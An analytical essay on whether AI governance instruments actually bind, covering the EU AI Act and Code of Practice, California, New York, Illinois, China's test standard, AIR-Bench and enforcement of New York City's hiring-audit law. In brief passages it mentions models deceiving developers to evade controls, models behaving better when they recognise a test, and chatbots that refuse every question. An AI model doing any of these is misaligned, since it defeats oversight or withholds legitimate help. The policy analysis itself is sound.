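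Critics of state regulation have a better argument that does not depend on the total. R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* objects less to the volume of bills than to the spread of bad ideas from one state to another. Ball, for example, describes how legislators in nearly 20 states took up bills modeled on Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, though almost all of those bills failed. A Lawfare article argued that if even a handful of states copied New York's RAISE Act, which at that stage would have required annual outside inspections, AI companies might need different auditors in different states. A few demanding laws could cost those companies more than hundreds of budget items and study commissions.

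## Does a document that mentions a risk require anyone to act on it?

How demanding a law is depends on what it obliges people to do. Political scientists have two established ways of recording this. They can grade a whole law or agreement on how firmly it binds, how precise it is and who settles disputes about it, or they can go through it sentence by sentence and record who must do what.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

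*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) grades international agreements, from arms treaties to loose statements of principle, on three dimensions. Obligation is how firmly an agreement binds the parties in law. Precision is how clearly it defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is how much authority the parties give to courts, agencies or other outsiders to interpret the rules, apply them and settle disputes.

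An agreement can be strong on one dimension and weak on another. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is binding and precise but gives outsiders hardly any authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, on security and cooperation in Europe, is moderately precise, but its signatories made clear that it was not legally binding. The 1985 convention to protect the ozone layer was binding but mostly general. Governments added detailed rules two years later in the Montreal Protocol.

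Even binding texts differ in how strongly they oblige anyone to act. Abbott and colleagues rank commitments from unconditional duties, through duties with escape clauses and duties that only urge action, down to explicit statements that the text is not binding. The UN climate convention requires its parties to limit greenhouse gas emissions, but only after considering their own development priorities. Members of the International Monetary Fund need only "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies. A coder who looked only for mandatory wording would record a duty in both texts.

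A rule can get high grades on all three dimensions without being strict. Abbott and colleagues leave how demanding a rule is and whether anyone obeys it out of the grades, so that researchers can ask separately whether binding and precise rules work better.

### Taking a rule apart

Crawford and Ostrom (1995), in *A Grammar of Institutions*, devised the sentence-by-sentence method. For example, the statement that a driver must stop at a red light or get a ticket has an actor (the driver), a word such as "must" or "may", an action (stopping), a condition (a red light) and a sanction (the ticket). Crawford and Ostrom call a statement with all five parts a rule. They call it a norm if it lacks a sanction, and a strategy if it also lacks the "must" or "may".

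A sentence can therefore be complete without requiring anyone to act. *IG Parser* (2025), which describes software for this kind of coding, lists only the actor, the action and the context as required parts.

*A Systematic Approach to Institutional Analysis* (Basurto, Kingsley and colleagues, 2010) applied the method to two pieces of American legislation, a 2005 Georgia abortion bill and a section of a federal transport law, after excluding titles, definitions and preambles. Four of the abortion bill's 117 statements carried an explicit sanction, and all four concerned doctors who fail to file reports on time. None of the 128 statements in the transport section had a sanction.

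People could still be penalized for ignoring the other 241 statements. Basurto and colleagues counted only sanctions written into the text they were coding, and a different law may set the penalty. Regional planning bodies that disregard the transport section, for example, can lose federal funding. The researchers think nearly every statement would have qualified as a rule if they had taken the whole legal system into account.

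The coding also showed who has to act. Of the abortion bill's statements, 52 were addressed to Georgia's Department of Human Resources, 28 to doctors or their agents and only four to women or girls seeking an abortion. A reader who knew only the bill's subject would probably not expect so much of it to be about an agency's paperwork.

Two people coding the same text agreed on the words expressing duty and permission in 94% of cases for the abortion bill and 85% for the transport section. They also agreed on every sanction, but there were very few, which makes agreement easier. They agreed on conditions in the transport section only 45% of the time, often because one coder read a phrase as part of the action and the other read it as a limit on when the duty applied.

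Layout also affects the number of statements. Basurto and colleagues count one statement when a sentence gives an agency four tasks separated by commas, but five when the same tasks are set out as a lettered list. Counting provisions instead of documents therefore still requires deciding what counts as one provision.

### Loss of control in a recital, an article, a code and a declaration

Loss of control is the risk that people will no longer be able to direct or stop an AI system. The European Union's AI Act refers to it in Recital 110, which states that "international approaches" have identified a need to pay attention to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", among other risks.

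The corresponding duty is in Article 55, which applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. According to the text on RGPD's *Article 55* page, these providers "shall" assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level.

A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way for companies to meet that duty. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces the relevant part. Governments made a looser commitment in the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 countries and the European Union warned of problems of control in almost the same words as the recital and resolved to work together on making AI safe.

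The table breaks the four texts into the parts of Crawford and Ostrom's grammar.

| Part | Recital 110 | Article 55 | Code of Practice, Measure 1.2 | Bletchley Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | "International approaches" | Providers of models with systemic risk | Providers that sign the Code | Governments that signed |
| Must or may | None | "Shall" | "Will" | "Resolve" |
| Action | Have identified a need for attention | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Carry out a full process of assessment and mitigation | Work together on safe AI |
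| Condition | None | When risks may come from developing, selling or using the model | At least before placing the model on the market | None |
| Sanction | None | None in the article, but the Act has a separate chapter on penalties | None in the measure | None |

Only Article 55 imposes a legal duty, and it doesn't name loss of control. That risk is named in the recital, which doesn't oblige anyone to act. The Code links the duty to the risk by listing loss of control among four risks that providers must always assess, as CSET explains. The other three are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation.

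Someone who searched the AI Act for this risk would find it in the recital and could miss the article that matters. A tally of documents would count the Act, the Code and the declaration once each.

On Abbott and colleagues' dimensions, Article 55 is high on obligation but fairly low on precision. It is also high on delegation, because the Commission judges whether companies comply. The Code is voluntary but more precise. For example, a company must finalise its safety framework, the document describing how it manages systemic risks, at least two weeks before placing a model on the market. The declaration is low on all three dimensions.

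The Code is voluntary, but a company that refuses to sign it may have to show the regulator that its own approach is adequate. *Article 55* requires a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission.

Searching for mandatory words would not reliably identify what a document requires. In *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, Lawniczak (2025) found that the Act uses "shall" for duties, "shall not" for prohibitions, and "may" or "is empowered to" for permissions, but that "shall" sometimes has other functions. Some duties also depend on what a company believes. For example, the maker of a high-risk system must correct it when the maker considers, or has reason to consider, that the system breaks the Act. Some prohibitions have wide exceptions. The Act bans police from using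 live biometric identification in public places unless it is "strictly necessary" for one of several listed purposes.

### Scoring 21 governance instruments

Covi Franklin's April 2026 forum post, *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, scored 21 governance instruments from 0 to 3 on each of 29 risks. A reference in a preamble or a statement of principles earned at most one point. The average of the 609 scores was 0.64.

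Franklin also grouped the risks into eight categories, which gives 168 scores, and reported how they were distributed:

| Score | Meaning | Share of the 168 scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not addressed | 58% |
| 1 | Mentioned only | 30% |
| 2 | Provisions | 10% |
| 3 | Provisions and enforcement | 2% |

These shares imply a lower average than 0.64:

(0 × 0.58) + (1 × 0.30) + (2 × 0.10) + (3 × 0.02) = 0.56

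Rounding in the percentages can't account for the whole difference, because it could raise the average to 0.59 at most. The grouping itself can't either, because the eight category averages that Franklin reports have a mean of 0.63. The difference probably arose because Franklin rounded each instrument's category average to a whole number, and rounding down took away more than rounding up added.

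If so, the labels in the table are misleading. The EU AI Act averages 1.3 for "alignment and control", so at least one risk in that category must have scored 2 or 3, which means that the Act has provisions against it. But the average rounds to 1, so the whole category would count as "mentioned only". Similarly, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing dangerous capabilities, averages 0.3 for economic risks. It must mention at least one of them, but the average rounds to 0, so the category would count as "not addressed".

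Franklin's conclusion that nearly nine in ten combinations of policy and risk involve silence or non-operative language is therefore probably too strong. But at most 32% of the 609 cases can have provisions, because every score for a provision is at least 2 and the average score is only 0.64. By the same reasoning, at most 21% can have enforcement as well.

Averaging these scores is questionable because the scale is ordinal. A 3 is better than a 2, but nobody knows by how much. Suppose one law mentions three risks without acting on any of them, while another has enforced provisions against one of the three and ignores the other two. Both average 1. If the four levels were scored 0, 1, 4 and 9 instead of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the first law would average 1 and the second 3. If they were scored 0, 2, 3 and 4, the first would average 2 and the second about 1.3. All three sets of numbers put the levels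 in the same order, so the scale gives no reason to prefer one set.

Averaging scores across instruments can also understate how well people are protected. If one law dealt fully with a risk, scoring 3, and the other 20 instruments didn't mention it, the average would be 3 ÷ 21, or 0.14, even though people living under that law might be well protected. Adding another narrow declaration that didn't mention the risk would lower the average further without reducing anyone's protection.

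The scale also gives the same two points to "specific requirements, guidelines, or recommended practices". This helps explain why Anthropic's policy averages 2.3 for alignment and control, well above the AI Act's 1.3. Abbott and colleagues' dimensions would separate the two, since a company policy can be precise without being legally binding. Franklin recognises the difference, writing that compliance is "effectively optional" where an instrument has provisions but no enforcement. In Franklin's view, even a score of 3 indicates what the drafters intended, not whether the policy works.

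Franklin did the scoring alone, so there is no way to tell how often a second reader would have agreed, although the supporting excerpts and reasoning are public. Franklin also chose the 21 instruments for their prominence, geographic diversity and relevance to the most advanced AI, and a different set could have produced quite different figures.

Some of the 29 items counted as risks are remedies. Franklin lists "macroprudential AI regulation" and "crisis coordination mechanisms" among 11 that score close to zero. A government could use a different remedy for the danger AI poses to financial stability and still get no credit for it.

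### When vague rules work

Legislators often choose vague wording deliberately, and sometimes it works well. Lawyers distinguish precise rules, such as a speed limit of 50 miles per hour, from broad standards, such as a ban on reckless driving. Legislators who set a speed limit decide in advance what is unacceptable, whereas a ban on reckless driving leaves that decision to a court, which can take account of the weather, the traffic and the driver's reasons afterwards. Regulation that relies mainly on broad standards is called principles-based regulation.

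Competition law has long worked this way. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits conspiracies "in restraint of trade" and leaves the courts to work out what that means. The treaty that founded the European Economic Community explicitly banned price-fixing, which its drafters already knew they wanted to stop. It also included a general ban on agreements that distort competition, to cover whatever the drafters hadn't thought of. Court rulings and later regulations then built up a detailed body of law.

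A precise rule may be less strict than a vague one. Abbott and colleagues imagine drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour. A limit of 55 would not slow them down, but a sign telling them to drive slowly might, if they took it to mean 10 miles per hour below their usual speed.

Precise rules can also go out of date, which is a particular problem with AI, whereas a duty to use "state of the art" methods doesn't need amending each time the methods improve. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter warned, in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, that this threshold could soon cover hundreds of models. It covered only a handful when the Act passed, and the experts had written the chapter with 5 to 15 companies in mind.

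Whether a broad standard works depends largely on who interprets it. Abbott and colleagues argue that national legal systems can rely on standards because established courts and agencies gradually make the law more precise through their decisions. International courts and agencies are usually weaker, so governments often interpret their own obligations. The labour agreement attached to the North American Free Trade Agreement, for example, required each country to "provide for high labor standards". Abbott and colleagues write that many commitments are too general for anyone to meaningfully assess compliance.

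Vagueness can also be a sign that the parties never meant to commit themselves. Under the US State Department's manual, very general undertakings with no criteria for performance are often evidence of this. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, point out that governments, companies and activists often prefer softer, less precise arrangements, and that these have real advantages. A coder therefore can't tell from a vague sentence alone whether it will work like the Sherman Act or like the labour agreement. That depends on whether a capable regulator exists and has issued guidance, and whether courts have had cases in which to settle the meaning.

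Article 55 meets these conditions only in part. A regulator has the authority to assess compliance, though the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter thought the Commission's AI Office needed many more specialists. The Code provides guidance, and its drafters recommended updating it regularly. But the duties have applied only since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, so courts have had little time to interpret them.

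The guidance also leaves much to the companies. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) reviewed more than 40 regulatory documents from several countries and found that they set out the structure of a risk assessment in detail but gave too little practical help with carrying one out. Under the Code, a company that judges the risk from a model to be unacceptable must keep the model off the market or restrict the model until it has reduced the risk, but the company writes the criteria for what is acceptable. It must justify those criteria and show its framework to the AI Office, so how much the duty demands will depend on how closely the office examines the criteria.

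## Does it require a test, and is there a pass mark?

A company with a duty to assess a risk could meet it just by writing a short memo that calls the risk low. Finding out how dangerous an AI system is depends on whether someone has to examine it, by what method, and what result counts as a failure. The table sorts rules into five levels on this basis and shows what each might look like for chatbots that help fraudsters write scam messages.

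| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| No test | Companies should be aware that fraudsters use chatbots |
| Duty to assess | A company must consider the risk and record its conclusion |
| Duty to test by a method of its own | A company must try to make its chatbot write scam messages, in whatever way it thinks best |
| Prescribed method | A company must put 1,000 questions from an official list to its chatbot |
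| Prescribed method, pass mark and outside tester | A laboratory puts the questions, and the company can't sell the chatbot if it helps with more than 20 of them |

Rules don't always fit one level, since a rule can require an outside tester without setting a pass mark, or the reverse. A rule without a test isn't necessarily weak. A ban on using a certain kind of system can work without one, because enforcers only need to establish whether somebody used it.

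### Tests under the EU AI Act

Article 9 of the AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to test them before sale against measures and thresholds defined in advance. The law therefore requires a pass mark but lets each maker choose it. Suppose one firm decides that its software fails if it rejects qualified women 2 percentage points more often than qualified men, while another allows 10 points. Software with a gap of 5 points would fail at the first firm and pass at the second. The thresholds have to suit the product's purpose, so a regulator could object to the 10 points, but it would need its own view of the right number.

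Article 55, on the most capable general-purpose models, seems to go further. According to the text on the Future of Life Institute's AI Act site, companies must not only assess and mitigate risks but also evaluate their models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must also carry out adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The article doesn't name any protocols, although its wording suggests a prescribed method.

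The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the voluntary code that companies can follow to meet Article 55, calls for evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art". The company chooses among listed examples, including question sets, adversarial testing and "human uplift studies", which measure how much better people perform a harmful task with a model's help. It must also define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. It must leave a safety margin for mistakes, such as underestimating the model. But its estimate of how likely and how severe the harm would be can be a single word, such as "moderate".

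Recital 114 of the EU AI Act leaves open who should do the testing, referring to internal or independent external testing, "as appropriate". The Code of Practice is firmer. It requires companies to bring in qualified outside evaluators as well as doing their own tests, a requirement that AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* welcomed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a company can do without outside evaluators in two cases: if its model is comparably safe to one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. When evaluators do take part, they should get adequate access, which can include versions of the model with the fewest safeguards.

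Following all this doesn't guarantee that a company complies with the law. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* reproduces the Code's statement that adherence isn't "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act.

### What standards can add

The European Union normally leaves details like test methods to technical standards. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard that fits a law. If it accepts the standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, and a company that follows the standard is then presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. These are called harmonised standards, and using them is voluntary.

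Harmonised standards for AI have taken longer than planned. The Commission requested them in 2023 and wanted them by spring 2025. The preface to Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, published that November, describes work on key standards as "progressing slowly". In the study's interviews, companies and civil society groups disagreed about much of the Act, but both wanted harmonised standards. By the time the study was published, CEN and CENELEC had adopted special measures to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. Legislators have since given companies more time to comply with the high-risk rules.

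A finished standard may not contain a pass mark. The first draft standard to go out for public comment, in October 2025, was on quality management, which is mostly about how a company organises its work.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, is similar. It covers the policies, roles and procedures by which an organisation develops or uses AI. The organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, assesses its systems against them, decides what to do about the risks it finds and keeps records. An outside body can then certify that it has done so. Two companies can both keep their certificates even if one tolerates a dangerous error in one case out of a hundred and the other in one out of ten thousand. The certificate is evidence that somebody is in charge and follows a procedure, but customers can't learn from it how often the product goes wrong, although a company with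 a good procedure will probably notice more problems than one with none.

### California, New York and Illinois

The main duties under California's SB 53 are in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. A large developer of the most advanced models must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including setting thresholds for deciding whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe and using third parties to assess that risk. When the developer releases a model, it must summarise its assessments and their results and report the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though it could presumably report that none did.

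The word "test" doesn't appear in the section, so the statute by itself requires only an assessment. But developers have to comply with their own frameworks, so a company that promises a particular test in its framework must run it unless it changes the framework. It may do that if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Because the promises in a framework are binding while it is in force, cautious lawyers have a reason to promise less.

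The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists almost the same subjects but requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle them. Legislators dropped an earlier version's requirement for outside audits from the final law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Developers in New York must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes a reporting system in California too. Reporting lets the authorities know that something has gone wrong, but it doesn't replace testing beforehand. One kind of incident in the New York law is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The developer doesn't have to report this if it happens during an evaluation designed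 to provoke it, even though such an evaluation would offer the best chance of catching it early. The developer might still include the results in the summary it publishes when it releases the model.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* kept the audit requirement. Large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, the fee can't depend on the findings, and the developer must provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs. The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the part of the Act on frameworks, explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

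The auditor checks the developer against its own framework, and the Act doesn't specify how to test a model or how much risk is too much. Suppose Company A's framework forbids releasing a model that completes 20% or more of a set of dangerous tasks, while Company B's limit is 80%. If each builds a model that completes half the tasks, and Company A withholds its model while Company B releases its own, both could get a clean audit. The public could see the difference if both companies published their limits, though the law lets them redact details for reasons such as trade secrets and public safety.

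The numbers in the New York and Illinois laws determine who and what the laws apply to. None is a score that a model has to reach, though a reader who skims the laws could easily mistake some for pass marks. A model counts as "frontier" if its developer used more than 10^26 calculations to train it, and a developer counts as large if it had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A "catastrophic risk" involves more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

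### China's question banks

China has set a pass mark. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654-2025, covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. It requires at least 90% of a model's sampled answers to be free of 31 listed risks.

An appendix describes how to measure this. The service provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions and updates it at least once a month. The 17 risks that concern "socialist core values" and discrimination need at least 50 questions each, and the other 14 need at least 20 each. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random for people to check, and at least 1,000 for software to check.

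A chatbot that refused every question would do well on this test, so another test checks refusals. It uses at least 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse and 500 that it should answer, including some about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". In samples of at least 300 from each set, the chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

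With 1,000 questions, the 90% mark separates models fairly well. A model whose true rate is 88% has only about a 3% chance of passing, while one with a true rate of 92% passes about 99% of the time. But the mark applies to all 31 risks together. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions has 50 on terrorism and 50 on each of two other risks. A model could give unacceptable answers to all 150 and still score about 92.5% if the rest of its answers were acceptable.

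Providers also write the questions themselves, within these quotas. The standard suggests that they use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. This is sensible engineering, but if the same questions appear in the final test, the score will overstate how well the model handles questions it hasn't seen. Some of the companies that have to pass the test, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei Cloud, helped to draft the standard.

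The standard is also less clearly binding than its numerical thresholds make it look. The "T" in "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, and the appendix with the test methods is "for reference", although the 90% requirement is in the main text. But the standard supports the official process for registering AI services, which gives companies a strong reason to follow it. CSET, which translated the standard, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they update their models.

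The table compares these rules.

| Rule | Must the company test? | Who chooses the method? | Who sets the pass mark? | Must an outsider take part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | Yes | The company | The company | For some systems |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Yes | Unnamed "standardised protocols" | Nobody | Only "as appropriate" |
| Code of Practice | Yes | The company | The company | Yes, with two exceptions |
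| SB 53 and RAISE | It must assess | The company | The company | No |
| Illinois law | It must assess | The company | The company | An auditor checks compliance |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Yes | The standard | The standard | No |

A count of mentions would miss these differences, and for loss of control it would mislead. The New York and Illinois laws name a model "evading the control" of its developer or user as a catastrophic risk but set no test for it. The Chinese standard has the most exact tests of the group, but loss of control is not among its 31 risks. A summary of a document can also leave out its tests. The summary in ETO AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), the archive's entry for a draft of the Chinese standard, mentions data filtering, intellectual property and harmful output, but not question banks or pass rates.

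### Turning policies into tests

Researchers have also built tests directly from policy documents. In 2024, Yi Zeng, Kevin Klyman and colleagues extracted 314 categories of risk from eight government policies (from the European Union, the United States and China) and 16 company policies. They called the list AIR 2024. A companion project, AIR-Bench 2024, turned the categories into 5,694 prompts asking for something harmful and measured how often leading models refused.

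Refusal rates varied widely between models and between categories, so a risk could appear in a company's own policy even though its model complied with many requests in that category. The results are for 2024 models, which have since been replaced by several newer generations, so they don't show how current models rank. The method is still useful because it checks a written policy against what a model does.

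AIR-Bench has no legal pass mark, however, so nobody can tell from the law whether refusing 80% of the prompts in a category is enough. Its prompts are all requests that a model ought to refuse, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The Chinese standard has a second set of questions designed to prevent this. A test of refusals also works best for risks that show up in a single answer, such as a scam message or an insult.

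### Risks without an accepted test

Other risks are harder to test. A model may fail at a dangerous task because it can't do it or because the testers didn't try hard enough. The Code therefore has requirements for elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary in *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), testers must match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model and guard against deception by the model.

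Small choices in elicitation can decide the result. Some developers count a task as solved if the model succeeds in any of five attempts. A model with a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt would then have this chance of solving it:

1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67

If a rule set the limit at 50%, the model would be well under it with one attempt and well over it with five, so a pass mark means little unless the rule also specifies the test method.

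Loss of control is even harder to test for, because the test has to predict how a model would behave if it had a real opportunity to escape supervision, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. There is no agreed score below which a model is safe from this risk. Some risks can't be measured by testing a single model. "Competitive dynamics", for example, comes from companies and states racing each other.

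A duty to test for such risks may offer no protection. A company can run the best test available, find nothing and report that it has complied, even if the test would also have found nothing in a dangerous model. This could be worse than having no duty if the result reassures regulators and customers.

The usual reply is that nobody will develop good tests until somebody has to use them. A legal duty creates a market for outside evaluators and a reason to pay for research. The Code's requirement for "state-of-the-art" evaluations strengthens this incentive, since companies would have to keep up with any better test that someone published. The exception for companies that can't find an evaluator weakens it, since it relaxes the duty where evaluators are scarcest.

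The reply is most convincing for dangerous capabilities, where researchers know roughly what they want to measure and can compare methods. For loss of control, it is more of a reasonable hope. In either case, a company has little reason to publish a new test that makes its models look dangerous, because doing so would help its competitors and add to its own duties. SB 53 requires summaries of assessments and their results, but these may lack the detail others need to repeat or improve the tests.

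## Is the rule enforced, and does the enforcer have staff and money?

New York City's law on automated hiring tools would score well on almost any rating of its text. Local Law 144, enacted in late 2021, addresses the risk that software for screening job applicants disadvantages people because of their sex or race. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software. The city can fine violators $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. On Franklin's scale from 0 to 3, a law with both provisions and a means of enforcement scores 3.

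The law took effect in July 2023. Researchers and state auditors have since found that few employers publish audits, that nobody can tell how many should, and that the city department in charge did little to find out.

### What the audits measure

For software that picks which applicants go forward, the auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing the group's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that picks 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, American federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice harms a group.

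Local Law 144 doesn't adopt the four-fifths rule or any other pass mark. An employer whose software has an impact ratio of 0.5 meets the audit requirement by publishing the figure, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The law relies on job seekers to read the audits and avoid employers with biased tools, which should give employers a reason to use fairer ones.

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. They concluded that many of the tools could be breaking the four-fifths rule once missing data are counted. Suppose that in their example another 50 people applied without giving their sex, and the tool picked ten of them. If all 50 were women, the tool picked 50 of 150 women instead of 40 of 100, and the impact ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.67.

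The audits were also hard to find. The city keeps no public register, so Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching. Some employers posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the old results. One report disappeared from its website before the team had saved it properly.

They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. More than 98% of those companies use applicant tracking software, according to an industry report they cite. This gap may overstate noncompliance, because the law doesn't cover all such software and some of the companies may not be hiring in New York.

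### 155 students look for audits

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested how much an ordinary job seeker could find out. In October and November 2023, they had 155 trained Cornell University students search employers' websites and profiles on the job sites LinkedIn and Indeed for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked employers to correct any errors.

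| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both an audit and a notice that met the researchers' understanding of the law. The sample leaned towards companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it doesn't represent all employers in the city. The researchers also drew it from a list that included employers they already knew had posted audits, which probably made compliance look better than it was. The count of notices may be too low because the students didn't apply for jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants.

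These figures don't mean 95% of employers broke the law, because Local Law 144 covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* notes that employers can properly say the law doesn't cover them if human managers play the predominant role.

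Each employer makes this judgment itself and doesn't have to publish it. An employer without a posted audit may have no hiring software, may consider its software exempt, may have an audit it prefers not to publish, or may never have heard of the law. Some of these employers are breaking the law and others aren't, but a job seeker can't tell from a missing audit which are which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

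The public record doesn't show how many of the 267 employers with jobs in New York used software that the law covers, so we can't calculate what share of them complied with the duty to post audits. Fourteen employers posted audits. The compliance rate was 100% if only those 14 used such software, but 7% if 200 did.

Employers' own answers are inconclusive. Of the 26 that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said the law had kept it from using automated tools for jobs in New York, though it used them elsewhere. A search for audits would miss that effect.

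The audits that employers did publish were mostly reassuring, with 96% of their 386 impact ratios above 0.8. But an employer with a bad result has a strong reason to keep it private, since rejected applicants could use it in a discrimination lawsuit. The researchers reason in Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a summary of the study, that a company's lawyers may therefore consider it safer to break the law than to publish.

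### What the state's auditors found

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the department's enforcement "ineffective".

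The department mostly waited for complaints. State auditors made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

Few people complained under New York City's Local Law 144. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a post on a technology vendor's blog, reports that the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) received two complaints in two years. The department received 436 complaints about sick leave in 2024 alone, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Paid Safe and Sick Leave complaint statistics for 2024* (2025), and DCWP's *Worker Protection Data 2024* records 763 from freelancers under a law on late and missing payments.

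The kind of harm probably explains much of this difference. A system that depends on complaints works badly when the people affected can't see what happened to them. A freelancer knows when a client hasn't paid, but a rejected job applicant usually doesn't know whether software played a part, whether the law covered that software, or whether an auditor ever tested it.

The department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems, including doubts about the independence of the companies' auditors and the data they used. The department hadn't followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which has relevant expertise.

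The choice of companies was another weakness. The department took the 32 from lists that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had made of companies with published audits. The review therefore covered companies that had at least tried to comply, and it couldn't detect the most basic violation, using a covered tool without an audit.

Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no proactive powers of investigation, but the state's auditors concluded that it permits proactive enforcement and that the department rarely tried it. The department said it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. If the auditors are right, more staff would have made more difference than stronger wording in the law.

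Of the auditors' 13 recommendations, the department accepted ten in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff and consult the technology office. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a way of finding violators without complaints, or to investigate fully all 17 potential violations the auditors had identified. Nobody has therefore established how many of them were real.

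### The expected penalty

A company deciding whether to obey a law has reason to care about the size of the fine and about the chance of having to pay it. Economists combine the two:

expected penalty = chance of detection × fine

The relevant chance is the chance that the city both catches the company and fines it. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine under Local Law 144 at $547,500 a year, which is $1,500 a day for 365 days. They note that the law doesn't make clear whether violations are counted by tool, job posting or applicant, so the maximum could be much higher for a company that advertises many jobs.

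Suppose an audit costs $20,000 a year. An employer would gain financially by complying only if its chance of paying the maximum fine of $547,500 were above about 3.7% (20,000 ÷ 547,500). Suppose also that the audit would show bias, and that publishing it would create a 5% chance of losing a $1 million lawsuit. The expected cost of complying would then be $70,000, and the chance of paying the maximum fine would have to be above 12.8%.

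The state's findings give a rough idea of how low the actual chance may have been. In a system that runs on complaints, three things must happen before the city can fine anyone:

chance of detection = chance of a complaint × chance that it reaches the department × chance that the department recognises the violation

Suppose 10% of violators draw a complaint each year, a high estimate given how few people complained. A quarter of the test calls reached the department, and the department found one problem where the state's auditors found 17. A violator's chance of detection each year is then 0.10 × 0.25 × 1/17, or about 0.15%, and the expected penalty is about $800 a year.

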